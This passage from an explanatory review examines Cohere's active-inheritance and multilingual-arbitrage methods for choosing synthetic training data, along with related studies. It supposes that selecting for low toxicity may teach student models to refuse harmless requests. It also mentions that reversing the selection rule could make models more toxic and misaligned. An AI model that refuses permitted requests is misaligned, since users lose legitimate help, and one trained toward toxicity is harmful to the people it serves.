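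In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) survey 241 papers and criticise this practice across the field. They argue that when the same classifier filters the data and grades the model, neither step reveals the classifier's errors. Those errors are also systematic. Perspective API gives overly high toxicity scores to African-American English and to text about gay and transgender people, and it misses hostility that takes background knowledge to recognise. A student model trained on the lowest-scoring answers may learn to avoid some harmless subjects and dialects, and this would appear as an improvement on the final test.

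Choosing the lowest of several scores may make the problem worse. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) points out that Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias concentrate on higher scores, so they may help little when a developer compares mild answers. Hartmann and colleagues add that the tool reads only the first 501 characters of a text. That is roughly the first quarter of a 512-token answer, so the tool would miss anything toxic in the rest.

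However, there is good evidence that Perspective API's scores reflect human judgments of toxicity. Wang and colleagues asked people to rate 5,700 passages from 19 models, several of which had trained on text selected by Perspective. The models' average human ratings and average Perspective scores had a correlation of 0.97. This makes it unlikely that Cohere's student models merely lowered their scores without becoming less toxic. But a correlation between averages doesn't rule out unfair treatment of particular groups. Wang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much worse their model became at predicting sentences about different ethnic groups. It worsened slightly more for sentences about Hispanic people than for the others.

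Measuring toxicity with a second classifier would have been an easy check. *Get more for less* (2024), a study of how to choose fine-tuning data, uses both Perspective API and OpenAI's Moderation API. It is now nearly too late to repeat Cohere's experiment with Perspective API, which will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Exact repetition was already difficult because Jigsaw retrained the classifier without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which a later version labelled 49% fewer *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts as toxic.

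### Refusals

Some of the less toxic answers are refusals. Shimabucoro and colleagues give two examples of the students' improvement. In one, the trained model continues the start of a violent threat with a character who decides to seek help. In the other, it responds to the start of a crude political rant by saying that it cannot provide profanity or insults.

A polite refusal will almost always have a low toxicity score, so the selection rule favours one whenever a teacher generates it. Refusing may be the right response to a threat, but it is less obviously right for the 40,000 milder prompts. The published results do not include how many of the chosen completions were refusals, or whether the students refused harmless requests more often after training. The seven standard tests would not detect such a change either, because they mostly check which of a few given answers a model rates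 as most likely.

The student models were also trained on the kind of prompt used in the test. This may be why their toxicity scores fell by 21 to 29 points, while the score of Wang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model on toxic prompts fell by only about 10 points after training on text generated without such prompts, though the models and test procedures also differ. Cohere did not test whether selecting low-toxicity answers would prevent the rise in toxicity that follows training on ordinary Alpaca answers, which is the problem a developer is more likely to have.

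### Effects on other traits

After active inheritance, Llama-2-7B's average on the seven tests stayed within a point of its original 60.0, but Mixtral's fell from 70.2 to between 66.1 and 68.7, depending on the trait and the source of the candidates. On the harder science test, the Mixtral student trained on Llama-2-7B answers selected for diversity scored 50.6, down from 62.7. Shimabucoro and colleagues write that active inheritance causes no considerable change in general performance, which fits the Llama-2-7B results but not the Mixtral ones.

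Mixtral's decline probably comes from the weaker teacher rather than from selection. Mixtral scored 65.6 after training on unselected Llama-2-7B answers, and slightly higher, at 66.1 and 66.6, when the team selected that teacher's answers for diversity and for length. *Fine-Tuning Fine Points*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also notes the decline, but it presents the 65.6 as a result for randomly chosen answers. That figure comes from the passive inheritance experiment, and the benchmark tables do not include the students trained on randomly chosen answers.

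The team acknowledges that selecting for one trait can shift others and that it did not monitor those shifts. For example, selecting for lexical diversity might shorten a student's answers. Among the six students in the passive inheritance experiment, those with longer answers tended to have a less varied vocabulary. The student with the shortest answers averaged 134 tokens with an MTLD score of 64.4, and the one with the longest averaged 346 tokens with a score of 56.2.

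Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse, not Short*, found this effect in a related method. They generated pairs of short stories and trained models to prefer the more diverse story in each pair. When they selected pairs with an existing method that does not control for length, the preferred story was on average 50 words shorter than the rejected one. They then required the preferred story to be more diverse, to score higher with a reward model, and to be within five words of the other story's length. Training on only 3,000 such pairs increased the diversity of Llama-3.1-8B's writing with little loss of quality.

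The same remedy would suit active inheritance. A developer could discard candidates that fall outside a length range or below a quality threshold, then choose the most diverse of the rest. This works only for traits the developer thinks to measure, and it does not protect against subliminal learning.

### Scoring answers one at a time

Active inheritance scores each answer separately from the rest of the dataset. MTLD, for example, measures variety within an answer. If the selected answers to 52,000 prompts all used the same unusual words, each would score well, but the dataset would still be repetitive.

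Jiao and Xiong (2026), in *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, studied this weakness. They scored data by its usefulness for training rather than by a trait, measuring how much a model's error on a reference set changes when it trains on the data. They built groups of synthetic texts that covered from 1 to 20 topics but had nearly the same average score when they scored each text alone. When they scored each group as a whole, the scores differed widely.

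They then trained a 400-million-parameter model on groups chosen in different ways. Choosing by whole-group score improved results on free-form answer tests by 16.9% over the starting model, compared with 6.3% for individual scores and 4.7% for random choice. On multiple-choice tests, the three methods performed about equally. The size of the advantage is uncertain, since most of it came from a single reading test. With groups twice as large, that test showed no advantage over individual scores, and the overall lead on free-form answers shrank from about 11 percentage points to 4.

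The finding suggests checking the chosen dataset as a whole, though it does not show that Cohere's trait selection fails. It also gives another reason to distrust multiple-choice averages as evidence that selection did no harm.

### Selecting for harmful traits

The selection rule can also favor undesirable traits. A developer could keep the most toxic candidate instead of the least toxic one by reversing one sign in the code. The EMNLP version of the study warns that people could exploit the method in this way to make models misaligned. The preprint, released four months earlier, did not include this warning.

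Shimabucoro and colleagues did not test how well this would work. Their abstract describes steering models "in both directions", but its examples are increasing diversity and reducing toxicity, and the researchers never tried to both raise and lower the same trait. Toxicity may well be easier to raise than to lower, since five of their six student models became more toxic even when the training data wasn't selected for toxicity.

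## Multilingual arbitrage: choosing a teacher for each prompt

In multilingual arbitrage, a router decides which teacher's answer the student will train on for each prompt. Odumakinde and colleagues compared three routers.

| Router | What it uses | How it decides | Teacher answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The prompt's language | The developer assigns a teacher to each language in advance | 1 |
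| Reward-based | The teachers' finished answers | A reward model keeps the highest-scoring answer | 3 to 5 |
| Learned | The text of the prompt | A small model predicts which teacher would score highest | 1, after the router's own training |

### How the routers work

Fixed routing only makes sense if the developer already knows which model is best in each language, so the team trained four specialists from an 8-billion-parameter Cohere model, one each for Germanic, Slavic, Romance and East Asian languages (the last group also included Turkish). The specialists beat Aya 23 8B, Cohere's general multilingual model, in about 46% of comparisons and lost in 40%. Their training data included answers from Command R+, a much larger Cohere model, so some of the benefit of fixed routing may come from that model.

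Reward-based routing is active inheritance with a reward model as the scoring function $f$. The developer doesn't need to know the teachers' strengths and can add a new teacher at any time.

Learned routing tries to make the same choice without generating all the answers. The team fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, to predict from the prompt alone how the reward model would score each teacher. The training loss is

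$$\mathcal{L}(p,\mathbf{r})=\mathrm{KL}\big(R(p),\,\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{r})\big)$$

Here $p$ is a prompt, $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of rewards for the teachers' answers to it, and $R(p)$ is the router's prediction. The softmax function turns the rewards into shares that add up to 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the router's predicted shares are from these shares, and is zero when they match. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A router that predicted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would have a loss of about 0.08. It would still choose the right teacher, because it only has to give that teacher the largest share.

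Odumakinde and colleagues describe learned routing as nine times more efficient than reward-based routing because the pool contains nine teachers. However, no language had more than five candidates, and the average was about four. Training the router also required every candidate to answer about 60,000 prompts. If those prompts were spread evenly across the languages, the teachers generated about 250,000 answers to train the router and another 70,000 to train the student. Reward-based routing needed only 290,000. Learned routing would need fewer answers than reward-based routing only above about 80,000 student training prompts, slightly more than this experiment used.

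### Teachers, prompts and choices

The student was always Aya 23 8B. The team took 10,000 English prompts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and translated them into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Turkish and Ukrainian with the NLLB model. The nine teachers were Aya 23 8B itself, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, the four regional specialists, a Qwen2 model for Chinese and a version of Llama 3 for Turkish. For comparison, the team trained three students on one teacher's answers each, using Aya 23, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 as the teachers. GPT-4 judged the students' answers.

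The reward-based router distributed the training prompts as follows, in percent:

| Language | Aya 23 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Regional specialist | Single-language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 53.0 | 35.9 | 11.2 | none | none |
| Chinese | 18.7 | 26.9 | 8.6 | 15.0 | 30.7 |
| English | 18.3 | 1.8 | 60.0 | 20.0 | none |
| French | 26.7 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 20.2 | none |
| German | 27.9 | 35.3 | 18.6 | 18.2 | none |
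| Turkish | 36.9 | 33.6 | 8.9 | 20.0 | 0.6 |
| Ukrainian | 43.2 | 26.3 | 11.9 | 18.6 | none |

Four teachers each led in at least one language. Gemma 2 was the best single teacher overall but supplied less than 2% of the English answers. The Turkish model topped a public leaderboard for Turkish, yet the reward model almost never selected its answers, so either the leaderboard was a poor measure of answer quality or the reward model was unreliable in Turkish.

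### How the headline gain is calculated

The gains over the best single teacher are up to 28.1%, as the body of the preprint states. Its abstract incorrectly gives 56.5%. The table shows how often each student won and lost; the rest were ties.

| Router | Against the Gemma 2 student | Against the Aya 23 student | Against the Llama 3 student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 47.9% to 42.2% | 53.6% to 35.0% | 53.5% to 37.9% |
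| Reward-based | 49.3% to 38.5% | 57.9% to 31.6% | 55.3% to 33.8% |
| Learned | 45.0% to 43.6% | 50.9% to 35.0% | 50.9% to 41.1% |

Odumakinde and colleagues calculate a relative gain by dividing the gap between wins and losses by the loss rate. For reward-based routing against the Gemma 2 student, this gives

$$\frac{49.3-38.5}{38.5}=\frac{10.8}{38.5}\approx 28.1\%$$

The larger figure uses win and loss rates averaged over all three single-teacher students. The average win rate is 54.2% and the average loss rate is 34.6%. The gain is the difference between them, 19.5 points, divided by the loss rate, which gives 56.5%, apart from rounding. The ACL version correctly presents the two figures as separate results.

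Even the 28.1% gain can sound larger than it is, because a relative gain of this kind depends on the number of ties. A student that won 20% of comparisons, lost 10% and tied the rest would have a gain of 100%. If each tie counts as half a win, the reward-based student scored 55.4% against the Gemma 2 student. This is still a real advantage, because its win rate was 10.8 points higher than its loss rate, and the standard error of that gap is about 2.5 points if the 1,400 comparisons (200 in each language) are independent.

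### Variety of teachers or selection of answers

Using several teachers did not help by itself. A student trained on data from randomly assigned teachers lost to the one trained with reward-based routing by 56.2% to 25.6%, and lost narrowly to the one trained on Llama 3 alone, by 47.2% to 42.8%. Random routing may have been a weak baseline, because it ignored the prompt's language and could have sent some prompts to specialists in other languages.

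Training on every candidate answer also worked less well than choosing one, even though it gave the student several times as many examples. The reward-based student beat the student trained on all answers in each of the seven languages, by an average of 49.8% to 33.4%.

These results show that selection matters, but not that the selected answers need to come from different teachers. The single-teacher students trained on one unselected answer per prompt, while the reward-based student trained on the best of three to five. A fairer test would have had the reward model choose among four Gemma 2 answers to each prompt. Without that control, some or all of the 10.8-point advantage could come from best-of-k selection. Fixed and learned routing generate only one answer per prompt, so they don't benefit from such selection, and their leads over the Gemma 2 student were only 5.7 and 1.4 points, respectively.

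The team also tested a cheaper alternative: having Llama 3 answer the English prompts, then translating its answers. The resulting student lost by 55.7% to 37.4% to one trained on answers that Llama 3 wrote directly in each language, and by 54.4% to 39.5% to the random-routing student. Llama 3 was the strongest teacher in English, so the harm from translation seems to have outweighed the benefit of better original answers.

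### The weak case for learned routing

Learned routing's lead of 1.4 points over the Gemma 2 student is smaller than the standard error. The learned-routing student also wrote much longer answers, averaging 243 tokens in four of the languages, compared with 141 for the Gemma 2 student. If GPT-4 scores long answers higher, as model judges often do, the extra length could explain the whole lead. But length alone does not decide the comparisons, since the student trained on translations averaged 197 tokens and still lost to the random-routing student, which averaged 144.

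Length is less of a problem for reward-based routing, whose student averaged 164 tokens per answer. On three multiple-choice tests of reasoning and comprehension, where answer length doesn't matter, the students' average scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The Gemma 2 and learned-routing students both averaged 59.3, the reward-based routing student 59.5 and the fixed-routing student 59.9. Aya 23 scored 58.4 before any of this training.

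The choice of router model adds another uncertainty. The team also tried a router based on mT5, a 580-million-parameter model. Its student had larger average gains than the Gemma2-2B router's student, both over random routing (65.2% against 40.6%) and over the three single teachers (27.7% against 25.6%). The team preferred Gemma2-2B partly because its student did better against the strong Gemma 2 student. Learned routing's 1.4-point lead comes from that same comparison, so it may partly reflect the team's choice of the better of two results.

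### Gains by language

According to the ACL abstract, the largest improvements were in low-resource languages. In the seven-language experiment, those languages are Turkish and Ukrainian, which the paper classifies as mid-resource. Odumakinde and colleagues say the method is currently infeasible for languages with very little data because no suitable teachers exist.

The claim is also doubtful for reward-based routing. These are the relative gains over the single teachers:

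| Language | Reward-based | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 114.5% | 2.9% |
| Arabic | 75.7% | 43.4% |
| Ukrainian | 59.9% | 43.7% |
| English | 55.2% | 0.4% |
| Turkish | 52.2% | 59.6% |
| German | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| French | 22.5% | −4.4% |

With reward-based routing, the largest gains were in Chinese and Arabic, which the paper classifies as high-resource. It reports an average gap of 19.2 points for the two mid-resource languages and 13.2 for the five high-resource ones. Those figures would average 14.9 points over the seven languages, but the overall gap was 19.5. The high-resource figure therefore appears too low, and a value of nearly 20 would fit the other results. Learned routing fits the claim better, with its largest gains in Turkish, Ukrainian and Arabic.

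### The 23-language experiment

The ACL version adds an experiment in which the team again trained Aya 23 8B using reward-based routing, but with much larger teachers: Command R+ (104 billion parameters), Mistral Large 2 (123 billion) and Gemma 2 (27 billion). The team then compared the student with released models instead of with other students.

| Opponent | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 80.0% | 14.6% |
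| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.0% | 25.5% |
| Aya 23 8B | 61.5% | 30.9% |
| Aya 23 35B | 53.4% | 38.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.1% | 43.2% |

The student beat Gemma 2 9B in 19 of the 23 languages, with its widest margin in Hebrew (65.0% to 29.0%). It lost clearly in English (37.0% to 57.0%), French (35.0% to 55.5%) and Spanish (41.0% to 52.5%), and very narrowly in Japanese.

Odumakinde and colleagues summarise these results as an average relative gain of 153.5%. They calculated the gain over each of the five opponents and then averaged them, so the 448% gain over Mistral 7B dominates the average. Averaging the win and loss rates first, as they did for the 56.5% figure, would give about 105%.

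This larger experiment had no single-teacher student as a control. Compared with the first experiment, the student had far larger teachers and about 19 times as many prompts, and either change could explain why it did well. A student trained only on Gemma 2 27B's answers might have done just as well. The experiment shows that the complete recipe can produce a competitive 8-billion-parameter model, but the evidence that arbitrage beats a single teacher comes from the first experiment, where all the teachers had 7 to 9 billion parameters.

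### The reward model and safety

The reward model is proprietary, so outside researchers cannot repeat the selection exactly. Odumakinde and colleagues note that it was competitive with the best models on RewardBench, but that benchmark is in English. They report no test of how well the reward model's scores match the judgments of people who speak other languages, such as Turkish or Ukrainian.

The team did not test whether arbitrage affects safety. The preprint lists this as a limitation, but the ACL version drops the statement and adds no safety test. The missing test matters because a reward model that rejects toxic answers might not prevent the rise in toxicity that most students showed in the passive inheritance experiment.

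### Use in Aya Expanse

Cohere soon used arbitrage in released models. In *Aya Expanse*, Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe a family of 8- and 32-billion-parameter models for 23 languages. They trained a pool of teachers for different language groups and used an internal reward model, which they call the Arbiter, to choose the best answer to each prompt. They also paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to a prompt for preference training, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another.

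On m-ArenaHard, a translated set of difficult prompts, the older Aya 23 8B had a win rate of 39.1% against Gemma 2 9B. The new 8-billion-parameter model reached 48.2% after training on arbitrage data. Merging several versions of the model added 5.1 points, and preference training added another 7.1, for a final win rate of 60.4%.

Dang and colleagues present the first increase, of 9.1 points, as evidence for arbitrage. However, Aya Expanse also started from a newer base model than Aya 23, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. Switching the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini made a similar difference, raising the final model's win rate against Gemma 2 9B by 9.3 points. The team reported the lower figures from GPT-4o.

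The report also identifies a likely bias in the 23-language experiment. Aya Expanse 8B won 83.9% of comparisons with Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from the Dolly collection, but 70.6% on m-ArenaHard. Dang and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the Dolly prompts being easier and partly to the model's training on other Dolly prompts. The 23-language student was also trained on Dolly prompts, and its win-rate tests used only Dolly prompts.

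### Whether one teacher can be best everywhere

The case for arbitrage assumes that no teacher is best in every language. Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) tested this independently with newer models in *Polyglot Teachers*. They had ten teachers generate data in six languages and trained 240 students. They scored each teacher in each language, with 0 as the average, by combining the quality of its data with its students' results on cultural knowledge, chat and mathematics.

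| Language | Best teacher | Its score | Gemma 3 27B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Gemma 3 27B | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Czech | Gemma 3 27B | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| German | GPT-4o mini | 1.77 | 1.66 |
| Indonesian | Aya Expanse 32B | 1.15 | 0.21 |
| Japanese | Command A | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Spanish | Gemma 3 27B | 1.36 | 1.36 |

The premise holds in this group of models, since four teachers lead in at least one language. But Gemma 3 27B, the best on average, was first or close to it in every language except Indonesian, where it came fifth. Choosing the best teacher for each language with hindsight would raise the average score from 0.73 to 0.91, and Indonesian accounts for most of that increase. A developer who used only Gemma would lose little in the other languages.

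The best teacher is less clear from the students' test results alone. By that measure, IBM's small Granite 4.0 model was best for Arabic, and GPT-4o mini was best for German and Indonesian. Most teachers made the Arabic students worse than the base model, and a router can't fix that if every teacher in the pool is weak.

Miranda and colleagues also found that a teacher's size and benchmark scores did not significantly predict how well it taught. Llama 3.1 70B ranked ninth of the ten teachers, behind models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. This strengthens the argument for testing teachers instead of picking the largest. When testing is too expensive, Miranda and colleagues suggest using a teacher from the same model family as the student, as long as it is competent in the language.

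One result from Miranda and colleagues complicates the finding that translated answers make poor training data. When Gemma 3 27B answered prompts translated by a small version of NLLB, the data scored 0.80, no better than the 0.85 it scored when NLLB translated both prompts and answers. When Gemma 3 translated the prompts itself and then answered them, the score was 1.36. They conclude that unnatural prompts were the bottleneck. Odumakinde and colleagues used a larger version of NLLB and found a clear benefit from writing answers directly in the target language, but all their non-English prompts were machine translations, and better prompts might have improved every student.

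*Polyglot Teachers* supports the reason for arbitrage but does not show that arbitrage works, because it does not test routing. It cites a 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Find Your Optimal Teacher*, that uses a router to choose among several teachers, but for English.

### Combining answers instead of choosing one

Cohere Labs has since developed an alternative to selection. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Making, not Taking, the Best of N* that choosing the best candidate discards whatever was useful in the others. Their method, Fusion-of-N, gives all the candidates to a strong language model, the fusor, and prompts it to write one answer from their most informative parts. If one teacher explains a tax rule correctly and another gives a clearer example, the fused answer can contain both.

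The team tested the method in 11 languages, according to their 2026 conference slides. Fusion outperformed best-of-N selection both in improving a model's answers during use and in generating training data, according to a summary of *Making, Not Taking, the Best of N*. Cohere Labs has also used answer fusion, along with model merging, to train Tiny Aya, a small model for 70 languages (Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues, *Tiny Aya*, 2026).

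In arbitrage, the training answer can never be better than the best candidate. Fusion removes this limit, but it may bring back some of the dependence on one teacher. The fusor writes every training answer, so the student could pick up its style and its weaknesses in particular languages, even when the content comes from several models. A reward model can choose a bad answer, but it adds no text of its own.
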